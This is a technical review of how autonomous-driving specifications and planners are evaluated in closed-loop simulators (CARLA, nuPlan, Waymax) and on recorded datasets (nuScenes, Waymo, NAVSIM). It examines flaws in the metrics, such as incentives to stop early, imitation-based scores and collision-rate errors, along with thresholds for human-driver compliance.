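Versions 2.0 and 2.1 of CARLA's scoring differ when infractions accumulate. CARLA made the change because teams found that stopping partway along a route could score higher than finishing it. If a car runs one red light in every tenth of a route, version 2.0 gives it 10.3 points after three tenths and only 2.8 at the end, so it does best to stop early. Version 2.1 gives it 13.6 points after three tenths and 20 at the end.

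CARLA states that stopping early will no longer work, which is true if infractions come at a steady rate. But a car that has driven 90% of a route without an infraction and would hit a pedestrian in the last stretch scores 90 if it stops and 50 if it continues. The effective penalty for an infraction also depends on where it happens. If a traffic light is stuck on red 60% of the way along, a car with a clean record scores 60 if it waits and 71 if it runs the light and finishes. If the light is 80% of the way along, waiting scores higher, at 80 to 71.

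Under these coefficients, running four stop signs lowers the score as much as hitting one pedestrian, regardless of the speed of the impact. A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes scores 50, more than a car that drives perfectly but stops after 40% of the route. There is no separate penalty for crossing a lane line or braking harshly. An older alternative, *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, also scores lane centring and weaving.

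CARLA's rules favour passing the truck. When a scenario could block a car indefinitely, the simulator clears the way after four minutes, but the car receives a penalty of 0.4, the same as for running a red light. It can receive a further penalty of up to 0.4 for driving much slower than nearby traffic. The route also ends if a car takes no action for three minutes, so if the car just stands behind the truck, its route may end before the simulator clears the way.

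Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and CARLA advises against comparing them. Under version 2.0, the winner of the 2024 challenge's sensor track scored 6.9 out of 100, 23% ahead of the next team (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!*). CARLA's sample results show a penalty factor of 0.8 for running a single red light, which neither formula produces, so anyone reimplementing the score should be careful with those results.

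Bench2Drive runs in CARLA with reactive traffic and reports two results, a driving score and a success rate. Yang and colleagues collected published figures for systems that developers had refined after initial training on human driving. In July 2026 the highest in their survey belonged to TakeVLA, with a driving score of 89.72 and a success rate of 73.73%. The two measures disagree about some of the others:

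| System | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 88.30 | 70.50% |
| Drive My Way | 82.72 | 71.56% |
| TakeAD | 71.39 | 40.83% |
| VDRive | 66.25 | 50.51% |

MAPLE has a higher driving score than Drive My Way but a lower success rate, and the ranking of TakeAD and VDRive also reverses between the two measures. Choosing a measure means choosing a specification, because success rate gives no credit for nearly succeeding and so favours a system that fully succeeds more often over one that often comes close.

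nuPlan uses a gated score for closed-loop tests. Hajieghrary and colleagues built a planner around a score of the same type, in which a collision or leaving the road closes a gate, and the rest is a weighted combination of progress along the route, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. Unlike in CARLA, finishing the route cannot make up for a collision that closes the gate. Behind the truck, a score built this way favours a clean pass over an endless wait, because progress counts and crossing the lane line has no term of its own.

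### Changing the specification and keeping the planner

A fair comparison of specifications keeps the planner and the scenarios fixed. This is easy with the planner that Hajieghrary and colleagues built around a nuPlan-style score. It generates 15 candidate plans by combining three sideways positions with five target speeds, simulates each for three seconds, and follows the one with the best score. An engineer can replace the scoring function and leave everything else unchanged. However, if none of the 15 candidates goes round a truck, no specification can make the car pass it.

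The paper's main experiment used a different planner, which looks for the trajectory with the lowest total penalty. The penalties come in four tiers, weighted 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Like other weighted sums, the total approximates a rulebook's priorities without guaranteeing them. Hajieghrary and colleagues then removed the priority order by giving all four tiers a weight of 10,000, roughly their geometric mean, and ran the planner through the same 150 scenarios.

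The researchers compared each version of the planner with a replay of the recorded human driver. On 16 safety and regulatory rules, the tiered planner's average compliance was 0.04 percentage points below the human's. With equal weights instead of tiers, it was 0.91 points below. The equal weights may have caused this by weakening the safety penalties, so the researchers raised all four weights to 100 million. Compliance was then 1.03 points below the human's, which suggests that the order of the tiers mattered more than the size of the weights.

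The effect is small. The 95% confidence interval for the tiered planner runs from 1.07 points below the human to 0.52 above, which includes the result without tiers, although a direct comparison of the two versions might separate them better. The scoring also wasn't independent of the planner, because the 25 rules came from the same rulebook framework. The experiment therefore shows that a planner designed to put safety first complies slightly better with safety rules, but not whether people would prefer the resulting driving. Twelve of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, had no dedicated term in the planner, so it was optimising a different specification from the one used to score it.

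### Scores that reward imitation

Two of the 25 rules compared the ego vehicle with the recorded human driver. The ego vehicle violated the first whenever it was more than 2.4 metres from where the human had been at that moment. It violated the second whenever it was more than 4 metres away or its heading differed from the human's by more than about 23 degrees. A replay of the human drive scores 100% on both by definition, however badly the human drove.

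Hajieghrary and colleagues illustrate this problem with an empty road that has two lanes in the same direction. One car follows the recorded path in the first lane, and another makes the same movements in the second. They do equally well on every rule about safety, law and comfort, but only the second car breaks the rules on matching the recording. At the truck, these rules would penalise a car for passing safely if the recorded driver had waited, and for waiting if the driver had passed.

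In the experiment, the tiered planner scored 10.1 points below the human on the two matching rules, compared with 0.04 on the 16 safety and regulatory rules. This gap changed the overall result. The researchers counted differences of up to half a point as ties. When they averaged the scores on all 25 rules, the planner did worse than the human in 44 scenarios and better in 32. With the 16 safety and regulatory rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

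Two simpler planners showed the same pattern:

| Planner | Safety and regulatory rules | Matching the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|
| tiered planner | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| planner with 15 candidates | 91.5% | 67.9% |
| simple reactive planner | 91.8% | 33.0% |
| replay of the human | 93.7% | 100% |

The planners differ by about two points in how well they follow the safety and regulatory rules, and by 57 in how closely they resemble one human driver. The tiered planner scores high on resemblance partly because it uses the recorded path as a weak guide. Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend reporting resemblance as a separate score. They say nuPlan's closed-loop score and Waymax already exclude it from any overall ranking, so the recommendation mainly concerns teams that write their own lists of rules.

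The near-tie with the human also hides differences that a rulebook would treat as important. The tiered planner was 2.9 points worse than the human at staying off surfaces where cars cannot drive, 2.3 points worse on speed limits and 2.1 worse on staying within the drivable area. It was 2.6 points better at keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead and 1.9 better on sideways clearance, and these gains cancelled the losses in the average. But the paper's catalogue places both rules about road surfaces well above the one about following distance, so under strict priority a better following distance could not make up for leaving the road. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may not reflect better driving, because a replayed human cannot react to the simulated traffic.

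Replays of the human driver complied with the sideways-clearance rule only 55% of the time and with the following-distance rule 86% of the time. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute these low scores largely to dividing the violations by all time steps, including those where a rule does not apply, but counting those extra steps can only raise a compliance score. Strict thresholds are a likelier cause, since the rules require 1.25 metres of sideways clearance and a gap of at least 2.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead. If ordinary drivers break a rule almost half the time, its threshold needs validating before anyone uses it to evaluate a planner.

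### Searching for failures

A fixed set of scenarios can miss a combination of speeds and distances that makes the car break its specification. *Falsification* searches for such combinations. An engineer describes a scenario with ranges instead of fixed numbers, and software searches those ranges for values that cause a violation.

Chang and colleagues write their scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing such situations. In one example, another car approaches an intersection at 7 to 10 metres per second, and the ego vehicle starts to brake when it comes within 10 to 20 metres of any object. According to *Falsification of Driving Systems*, the documentation for their ScenicRules benchmark, the software picks a value from each range, simulates the run, scores it against the rulebook, and uses that score to choose the next values. Users can also choose values at random or spread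 them evenly. Chang and colleagues used a multi-armed bandit, a method that splits the simulations between values that have already produced bad runs and values it has rarely tried.

They also had to decide which scenarios to search. With up to three other road users, their generator can produce over a million combinations of manoeuvres and positions. They encoded each scenario as a short list, such as "ego turns right; another car ahead goes straight", and measured the difference between two scenarios by counting the entries that differ. An algorithm then repeatedly added the scenario that differed most from those already chosen. It selected 100 of the 1,616 scenarios with two other cars, and 100 of the 3,232 with two other cars and a pedestrian. Every scenario left out differs from a chosen one in at most two entries.

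However, changing just two entries could turn a car that follows the ego vehicle into one that turns left across its path. The method also covers only the manoeuvres on its list, which includes going straight, turning, changing lanes and following a lane. The list omits standing still, so the common scenarios don't include the stopped truck.

To cover rarer situations, Chang and colleagues added 27 near-accident scenarios based on collision reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model converted a summary of each report into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds, and most of the programs needed only minor manual corrections.

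They tested two driving agents in 30 runs of each scenario. One was a rule-based planner that follows a given path. The other had learned to drive by trial and error in MetaDrive. Their error values, scaled so that 0 means no broken rules and 1 means that every rule was broken, were as follows:

| Scenarios | Average error, rule-based | Average error, learned | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, learned |
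|---|---|---|---|---|
| common, cars only | 0.127 | 0.134 | 76.6% | 96.9% |
| common, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 0.161 | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| near-accident, cars only | 0.470 | 0.252 | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 | 98.0% | 92.7% |

The learned agent did worse than the rule-based planner in the common scenarios but much better in the near-accidents, so the overall ranking depends on how many scenarios of each kind the test includes. If every scenario counted equally, the averages would differ by less than 0.007, with the learned agent probably just ahead. Near-accidents are far rarer on real roads than in the test (27 of 227 scenarios), and weighting the scenarios by how often they occur on real roads would put the rule-based planner ahead.

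The search is designed to find bad runs, so these averages don't estimate how often either agent would fail on the road. It also uses each agent's results to choose the next values to test, so the two agents may be tested on different values. The percentages of runs with a violation are even less informative, because a trivial violation counts as much as a collision.

Falsification is mainly used for verification, but the failures it finds can also help to validate a specification. In one scenario, the ego vehicle drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. In one run, the ego vehicle failed to yield and hit the other car. In another, it swerved and avoided the collision, but broke the rules against leaving the drivable area, the correct side of the road and its lane. Under the rulebook, the swerve is clearly better than the collision. Showing people both runs,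 along with versions in which the collision is slight and the swerve takes the car onto a pavement, would test whether they agree.

### How real the traffic is

In *Validating SuperHuman Automated Driving Performance*, Ajanovic, Klomp and colleagues (2020) accepted replayed traffic for testing perception but argued that it is unrealistic for testing a vehicle's decisions, because the vehicle's actions influence everyone around it. This objection applies fully to passing the truck, where success depends on whether an oncoming driver slows down.

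Reactive traffic that follows the IDM keeps a sensible distance from the vehicle ahead, but the model has no rule for letting a waiting driver through. Hajieghrary and colleagues report on two studies from 2025 that replaced the IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues used learned models of other drivers and found that tests with IDM traffic had overestimated how well planners drive. Some planners' scores dropped more than others', which changed the ranking. Peng and colleagues built nuPlan-R, a version of nuPlan with learned reactive traffic, and found that planners based on machine learning did better relative to other planners than before.

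These findings also make comparisons between specifications less reliable. A specification that allows a car to pass the truck only when the road is completely clear would perform similarly in most simulators. One that requires the car to edge out and see whether oncoming drivers yield could look reckless or excellent, depending on how the simulated drivers respond.

Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that rules about matching the recording explain part of the drop in scores, because a recorded path becomes harder to follow when other vehicles react. However, in their own review of nuPlan they found no such rule in its closed-loop score, which weakens this explanation. Learned traffic models answer the objection more directly, but a model that reproduces common behaviour well may have been trained on very few examples of drivers faced with an autonomous car halfway out from behind a truck.

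### From the simulator to the road

Simulation would still differ from real driving even if the simulated traffic were perfectly realistic. In the Waymax tests, the planner knew exactly where everything was, and its commands took effect without delay. Hajieghrary and colleagues say their results therefore do not establish how the planner would drive on a real road. A car that misjudges the speed of oncoming traffic might need a larger margin than the one in the specification that worked best in simulation.

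Neural rendering reduces the difference between simulated and real camera images, but realistic images don't ensure realistic consequences. Developers increasingly use world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop, for training. Yang and colleagues argue that pixel-level accuracy alone is not enough for this purpose, and that a model must also correctly predict collisions, the reactions of other road users, progress and traffic violations. The same standard makes sense for a simulator that tests specifications, because the rules measure these things.

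Checking simulation against real driving is difficult because real tests are scarce. They require vehicles, safety drivers and permits, which most academic groups cannot easily obtain. Yang and colleagues found some recent reports of road tests, but the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measurements differed so much that the results were hard to compare.

Ajanovic and colleagues proposed a compromise that divides the test between several settings. They modelled traffic on a 750-metre stretch of street in Sarajevo with three traffic lights. People drove the scenario in a driving simulator, and an automated planner drove it in software. A real car then reproduced the human and automated trajectories on an empty track, where the researchers could measure its motion and passengers could feel the ride without danger from traffic. The method works well for testing rules about comfort, which are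 hard to judge on a screen. It works less well for the truck, because it assumes little interaction between drivers.

### Scenario choice and cost

The choice of scenarios can change a result even when they all come from the same recordings. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose their 150 scenes for complexity, favouring those with many road users. When they repeated the test on 50 randomly selected scenes, the planner's shortfall on matching the human driver grew from 10.1 to 16.7 points, which they attribute to planners having more freedom on emptier roads. Its shortfall relative to the human on the safety and regulatory rules also grew, from 0.04 points to 1.0, although the median was zero.

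Better coverage takes more computing time. Each run in Chang and colleagues' search took about 20 seconds, so testing one agent 30 times in each of the 227 scenarios takes about 38 hours on a single machine. Comparing ten specifications this way would take about 16 days, though using several machines would shorten this. On the CARLA leaderboard, the organisers provide the computing and limit each team to 20 submissions a month. A team could use its monthly allowance to try 20 specifications, but the results would mainly show which of them best suited CARLA's own scoring method.

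Researchers can save time by storing the runs and rescoring them under each specification. This shows how the specifications rank existing driving, but not how the car would have driven if its planner had followed a different specification. Finding that out is the main reason to use closed-loop simulation.

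## Tests on large datasets of recorded driving

Recordings of real traffic show how other road users behave, but not what would have happened if the driver had chosen differently. Researchers use them to score a planner's trajectory against what happened on the road, and to score the human drivers against formal rules. Scoring the drivers tests a specification more directly, because the result does not depend on a planner.

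### What the recordings contain

The best-known dataset is *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), from nuTonomy, the company behind the rulebook experiments with the Renault Zoe. The team drove two Zoes through Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. They picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about 5.5 hours in all, from 15 hours of driving, favouring busy intersections, construction sites, jaywalkers and other difficult situations. For every half second, annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each vehicle, pedestrian and other relevant object. The dataset also includes a detailed map and the car's own speed, acceleration and steering angle.

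nuScenes is a perception dataset, which means that its makers intended it mainly for software that detects and tracks objects. Waymo's first open dataset is of similar size, but has boxes ten times a second. The later Waymo Open Motion Dataset is much larger, with 103,354 segments of 20 seconds from six American cities, or about 574 hours. It lists the position, speed and size of each road user, together with lanes and traffic signals. Waymo's researchers selected the data for interactions between road users and used software to label their movements, as they explain in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

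Checking a driving rule mostly requires bounding boxes and a map. A short program can use them to work out how far a car was from the vehicle ahead, whether it left its lane and how fast it was going. Testers don't have to build a simulator or invent the behaviour of other drivers. Checking is also fast, because a computer can score thousands of scenes at once, whereas a closed-loop run has to proceed one step at a time.

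### Distance from the human driver

The simplest way to score a planned trajectory is to measure how far it is from the path the human took. If d₁ is the distance between the planned and recorded positions at the first time step, d₂ the distance at the second, and so on up to the last step T, then

average displacement error (ADE) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

final displacement error (FDE) = d_T

Papers that use nuScenes usually call this distance the L2 error and report it for plans of one, two and three seconds.

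Suppose the recorded driver waits eight metres behind a stopped truck for three seconds while the oncoming lane is clear. One planner has the car pull out to pass. Another has it edge forward and stop with its front across the lane line, where it would block oncoming traffic without getting past the truck.

| Plan | Distance after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
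| pulls out and passes | 1 m | 4 m | 9 m | 4.67 m | 9 m |
| stops across the line | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 1.5 m | 2.5 m |

The safe pass scores about three times worse than the bad stop. If the recorded driver had passed and the planner had waited, the ADE would also have been 4.67 metres, because displacement error measures the distance between the two choices and counts the human's as correct. Used as a specification, it requires the planner to be where the recorded driver was, a requirement that Hajieghrary and colleagues recommended reporting separately from the rules on safety and law.

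### Collisions with cars that cannot react

A second common measure is the collision rate, the percentage of plans in which the ego vehicle overlaps another road user within a given time. To compute it, the software places a box the size of the ego vehicle at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps the recorded box of another road user at that moment. Helou and colleagues cited this test as their example of a metric computed on perception data, and took it from *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021).

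Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Uber's self-driving unit, had a private dataset of 6,500 scenarios from several North American cities. They compared their planner with four simpler ones on 1,000 of them. These are the results for three seconds ahead:

| Planner | Distance from the human | Collision rate | Plans touching a solid yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitates human drivers | 1.92 m | 1.72% | 5.38% |
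| extrapolates from its own past positions | 2.03 m | 1.81% | 6.73% |
| the new planner | 2.35 m | 0.78% | 2.99% |
| keeps to the lane and follows the vehicle ahead | 2.80 m | 2.39% | 0.64% |
| minimises a hand-written cost | 2.99 m | 2.21% | 5.02% |

A different planner comes first in each column. The planner that extrapolates from its own past positions uses no information about other vehicles. It stays closer to the human's recorded trajectory than the new planner does, but collides more than twice as often. Zeng and colleagues point out that the two planners closest to the human were trained to minimise that distance, and acknowledge that the recorded trajectory is only one of many that a person might have driven.

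Their collision rate has its own weakness, because the recorded vehicles cannot brake in response to the ego vehicle. Suppose the truck is 30 metres ahead and the recorded driver approaches at a steady 10 m/s before pulling out around it. Another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. The planner waits behind the truck instead, braking at 4 m/s² and stopping after 12.5 metres. The car behind repeats its recorded movement, covers 30 metres in three seconds and ends up 2.5 metres inside the ego vehicle. A real driver who took a full second to react and then braked equally hard would have stopped five metres short. The test still counts a collision, which penalises the planner for waiting.

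Replay can also make a plan look safer than it is. If an oncoming driver slowed down to let the recorded driver pass the truck, the oncoming car slows down in the replay whichever planner is being tested, even one that pulls out much later and more abruptly.

NAVSIM deals with part of the problem by counting only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. Other vehicles in its first version still follow their recorded paths, as *MORE* (2026) describes, but the planner normally loses no points if one of them hits the ego vehicle from behind. This is fair to the planner that waits behind the truck, but lenient towards one that brakes hard for no reason. Such a planner loses points for comfort and progress, but not for risking a collision.

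### Errors in the calculation

Simpler mistakes also distorted the collision rates on nuScenes. Much of the software divided the road into squares and marked a whole square as occupied if an object covered part of it. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that with half-metre squares, about 2% of the human drivers' own trajectories registered as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. With 0.6-metre squares, the figure rose to 3%.

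Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found two further faults. The usual code assumed that the ego vehicle kept the same heading throughout the plan, so in turns it missed some collisions and counted others that would not have happened. It also averaged over the six half-second steps of a three-second plan, so a plan that hit a car only in the last step counted as one sixth of a collision. Li and colleagues instead estimated the ego vehicle's heading from its path and counted any overlap as a full collision.

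Even a correct collision rate can encourage bad driving if researchers use it alone. UniAD, a system that plans from camera images, had an extra stage that moved its planned trajectory away from other road users. Li and colleagues also measured how often a plan ran into the edge of the road, which they call the curb collision rate. The extra stage lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. It had been steering the car off the road to avoid other traffic, which neither of the usual measures was designed to detect.

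### Planners that did well without looking

By 2023, nuScenes had become the usual dataset for testing systems that plan directly from sensor data. Zhai and colleagues at Baidu tested whether scoring well on it required any understanding of the scene. They built a very small neural network that used no camera or lidar data. Its input was 21 numbers encoding the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

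The network built by Zhai and colleagues had an average L2 error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, a leading system that used cameras. Its collision rate was slightly worse, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but they calculated that this difference came from only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. They called the network "an impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

The command also gave the network partial information about the answer in advance, because the researchers followed common practice and derived the command from the recording. If the car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds, the command was "turn left". The camera-based systems tested with the same kind of command had the same advantage. Adding the command reduced the network's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

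Li and colleagues removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them, and trained a similar network called Ego-MLP. They also tested the existing systems with and without information about the car's own motion. These are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds:

| Planner | Information used | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | own motion | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
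| VAD-Base | cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD-Base | cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| straight on at current speed | own motion | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

A car that continued straight at its current speed had a lower L2 error than either camera system without motion data. Li and colleagues attribute such results largely to nuScenes itself, since the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. Caesar and colleagues had chosen difficult scenes, but even a scene with a jaywalker can consist mostly of driving straight.

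The researchers then fed VAD-Base blank images. It could no longer detect anything, yet its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and set the speed input to zero, the error jumped to 6.16 metres. The curb collision rate fell by half, because a car that hardly moves rarely reaches the edge of the road. The new measure therefore fails to penalise a car for not making progress, as does a specification that lets a car wait behind the truck forever.

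These results concern planners, but they show why average displacement is a poor way to compare specifications. Suppose two specifications produce identical plans except at stopped trucks, where the plans are 4.67 metres apart. If a stopped truck appears in one of every 200 test samples, the specifications' average errors can differ by at most 2.3 centimetres, so both would look equally good on a leaderboard.

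Practice has changed unevenly since then. *OmniScene* (2025) still describes nuScenes as a standard benchmark for planning as well as perception. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports the nuScenes L2 error but adds results from NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, and checks how much its planner depends on an accurate speed reading. By 2026, many papers on planning from sensor data reported NAVSIM's rule-based scores. NAVSIM draws on about 120 hours of nuPlan recordings and, as *SV-WAM* (2026) explains, filters them to emphasise scenes where holding a steady course is not enough to drive well.

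Readers still have to check which version of a score is reported. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks some EPDMS results with an asterisk because they come from older code, written before NAVSIM's maintainers corrected the exemption for faults the human driver also committed. A planner may rank higher in a table partly because its score was computed with the corrected code.

### Human drivers measured against traffic rules

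Recordings can also test a rule without a planner. If trained or ordinary drivers constantly break the rule, either the rule or their driving needs attention.

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, applied two rules to the vehicles in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. German law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To make this measurable, the researchers used the three-second rule, a recommended practice in the United States. They multiplied each car's speed by three seconds and checked whether another vehicle was within that distance. If so, the score was

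actual gap / distance covered in three seconds

and otherwise it was 1. A car travelling at 10 m/s should leave 30 metres, so with a gap of 24 metres it scores 0.8. For the speed limit, the score was the limit divided by the car's speed, or 1 for a car at or below the limit.

The average score was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. More than half of the drivers kept the full three-second distance throughout, and almost 80% had an average distance score of at least 0.75. Drivers strictly obeyed the speed limit more than 60% of the time, and their speed scores rarely fell below 0.75. Bogdoll and colleagues take this to mean that few drivers exceeded the limit by more than 25%, but under their formula a score of 0.75 corresponds to a speed 33% above the limit.

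These figures depend on what is counted. Drivers with nobody ahead score 1 for distance, so they count as following the rule. For speed, the researchers left out every vehicle travelling at less than 80% of the limit, to exclude parked cars and traffic jams. All of those vehicles were obeying the limit, so including them would have raised the average score. The lowest distance scores came mostly from data errors in which the boxes of two vehicles overlapped.

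The threshold also affects them. At 20 m/s, the three-second rule requires a gap of 60 metres, compared with about 40 metres in the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A driver who kept exactly to the RSS limit would score 0.67 here, and so could count as safe in one study and as repeatedly breaking the rule in another.

### What trained drivers score on EPDMS

The audit in *DriveCritic* covers a complete scoring system. If EPDMS matched good driving, the trained drivers in NAVSIM's recordings should have come close to 1. On navtest, the set of scenes NAVSIM uses for testing, they averaged 0.90:

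| Sub-score | Human average on navtest |
|---|---|
| no at-fault collision, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision | 1.00 each |
| history comfort | 0.98 |
| traffic lights | 0.97 |
| extended comfort | 0.90 |
| lane keeping | 0.87 |
| ego progress | 0.87 |

The drivers failed lane keeping in about 13% of scenes and earned an average of 87% of the available credit for progress. On navtrain, the larger set used for training, they scored slightly higher, with 0.92 overall, 0.90 for lane keeping and 0.88 for progress.

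Putting the navtest averages into the EPDMS formula shows roughly how much each sub-score contributed to the missing tenth. Shortfalls in progress lowered the score by about four points out of a hundred, lane keeping by a little under two, and comfort by one and a half. Traffic-light failures lowered it by almost three, although the traffic-light sub-score looks nearly perfect, because a failure there reduces the whole score to zero.

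It seems unlikely that trained drivers disobeyed a traffic light in three scenes out of a hundred. Errors in the recorded state of the lights are at least as plausible, and Cao and colleagues cite faulty labels as one reason for their exemption. The audit evidently did not apply the exemption, since it would have given full marks to a driver who failed lane keeping. Applying it to the same averages would raise the human score to about 0.95. A planner that scores 0.93 on navtest therefore does better than trained drivers if their score is calculated without the exemption, and worse if it is applied.

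### Whether the rule or the driver is wrong

When a human driver breaks a rule, the rule may be too strict, or the driver may be wrong. A driver who moves 60 centimetres from the centreline for three seconds to give a cyclist room fails NAVSIM's lane-keeping test, though few people would want the driver to do otherwise. But if someone follows one second behind the car ahead at 100 km/h, that doesn't show that a one-second gap is long enough.

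Several methods settle this question without examining individual cases. Displacement error always treats the driver as correct. So does the planner by Zeng and colleagues, which is trained to assign a lower cost to the human trajectory than to any alternative the software generates. NAVSIM's exemption treats the driver as correct whenever a sub-score is zero. Scoring drivers strictly against the rules, as in the *DriveCritic* table, penalises every departure, whatever the reason. Bogdoll and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that society accepts small departures that keep traffic moving but not serious ones. This is sensible, but their data cannot show which departures count as small.

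How often people break a rule doesn't show whether the rule is right. A road-safety agency would be unlikely to raise a speed limit just because many drivers exceed it. A team also can't simply choose the specification that human drivers violate least, because a specification with no rules would have no violations.

The outcome of a scene usually doesn't show how risky the driving was, because so little goes wrong; the nuScenes cars never hit anything while recording. A driver who follows dangerously closely will almost always finish a 20-second scene as safely as one who keeps a long gap, so the recordings contain hardly any information about the difference in risk. Helou and colleagues point out that recordings of human driving are realistic but hard to obtain for rare or dangerous situations, which is where a specification matters most.

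Recordings also don't show why a driver made a choice. German law forbids people to drive so slowly that they hold up traffic "without good reason". *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022) uses this as an example of a rule too vague for a computer to check. If a car waits behind a truck for 20 seconds, the recorded positions and speeds would be the same whether the driver had seen someone about to step out from behind the truck or was looking at a phone.

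Finally, a recording contains only what the driver did, so there is no alternative to compare it with. A recording of someone crossing the line to pass the truck shows that one person preferred passing at that moment, but not how strongly, or whether the passengers and the oncoming drivers agreed. To find out, researchers have to construct the alternative and ask people to judge both.

### Using recordings to set thresholds

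Recordings are more useful once a team has decided that a rule is worth having and needs to set its threshold. The team can calculate how many drivers would break the rule at each possible threshold, then examine the scenes where a small change in the threshold alters the result.

For example, a team might consider reducing the three-second following distance to 2.25 seconds, which corresponds to a score of 0.75 in the study by Bogdoll and colleagues. More than half of the drivers already met the three-second rule throughout, and fewer than 80% averaged at least 0.75, so the change would bring at most about three in ten drivers into compliance. The other drivers who broke the three-second rule would still break the looser one at some point. These figures indicate how often a car obeying either version would behave differently from surrounding traffic, but they don't show that 2.25 seconds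 is safe. Other drivers may repeatedly move into the gap if a car leaves a much longer one than everyone else.

The same calculation can test a doubtful threshold, such as the sideways clearance that replayed human drivers often failed to keep in the Waymax tests. A team could plot the clearances that drivers leave beside parked cars, moving cars and cyclists, and check whether one minimum distance suits all three.

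Test results depend on how accurate the recordings are and where they were made. Caesar and colleagues located their car to within 10 centimetres, so nuScenes is not precise enough to support a choice between clearances of 1.20 and 1.25 metres. They chose their scenes from 15 hours of driving at an average speed of 16 km/h, which makes the dataset a poor guide to following distances on a motorway. Thresholds fitted to Boston may be unsuitable for Singapore, and thresholds fitted to a city where everyone follows too closely would make the car follow too closely as well. For rules that protect people from injury, a team needs separate evidence about braking distances and crashes before it relaxes a threshold to match what drivers do.

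## Whether cheaper tests predict closed-loop results

Scoring planners on recordings takes far less computation than simulating them in closed loop. If both methods ranked planners the same way, researchers could use recordings for everyday comparisons and simulate only the best planners. Scoring on recordings could then also become the common standard the field lacks, because even a small laboratory could run it. Several groups have tested the same planners both ways, and how well the results agree depends largely on what the score from recordings measures.

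### The nuPlan challenge of 2023

Besides its closed-loop score, nuPlan has an open-loop score, which measures how far a plan departs from the human driver's position and heading. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Daniel Dauner and colleagues compared planners on both scores and found that the rankings differed.

They built one planner for each test. For closed loop, they extended the IDM car-following formula, and the resulting planner drove better than any earlier one. For open loop, they trained a network on just the car's current motion and the centreline of its route. The network received no data about obstacles, such as a truck blocking the street, yet it scored higher than much more elaborate planners.

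The researchers then joined the two planners and won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 competitors. According to their summary on Motional's *2023 nuplan challenge* page, the closed-loop result depends mainly on short-term motion, while the open-loop result depends on forecasting the car's path further ahead. In closed loop, a new plan replaces the old one within a fraction of a second, so the car never drives the far part. In open loop, the far part counts heavily because plans usually stray furthest from the recording there. The winning entry used rules for the near part and a network to adjust the far part, so it did well on both tests.

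### One plan and four seconds of traffic

NAVSIM keeps the recordings but no longer scores a plan by its distance from the human driver. *NAVSIM* describes the test as follows:

1. The planner receives real camera images and lidar data, covering up to the last 1.5 seconds, along with the car's speed and acceleration. It also receives a command to go left, straight or right. The software derives this from the lane map, so it doesn't reveal where the human went, as the commands in nuScenes tests did.
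2. The planner produces one trajectory for the next four seconds and cannot revise it.
3. A controller steers a simulated car along the trajectory, updating its position ten times a second.
4. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does.
5. The software scores the result with the rules in PDMS and averages the scores over all scenes.

The planner therefore runs once per scene. A 15-second closed-loop test with ten decisions a second needs 150 runs, and if the planner uses cameras, the simulator must also generate images for almost all of them.

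Most recorded driving is too easy to separate good planners from bad ones. In NAVSIM's unfiltered scenes, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, compared with 91 for the human drivers. NAVSIM's developers removed the scenes in which this car scored above 80 and those in which the human scored below 80. In the remaining scenes, the car scored 22 and the humans 95. A network given only the car's own motion and the driving command scored 66 on the standard test set, while planners with cameras scored 83 or 84. On nuScenes, a similar network had matched the best camera systems.

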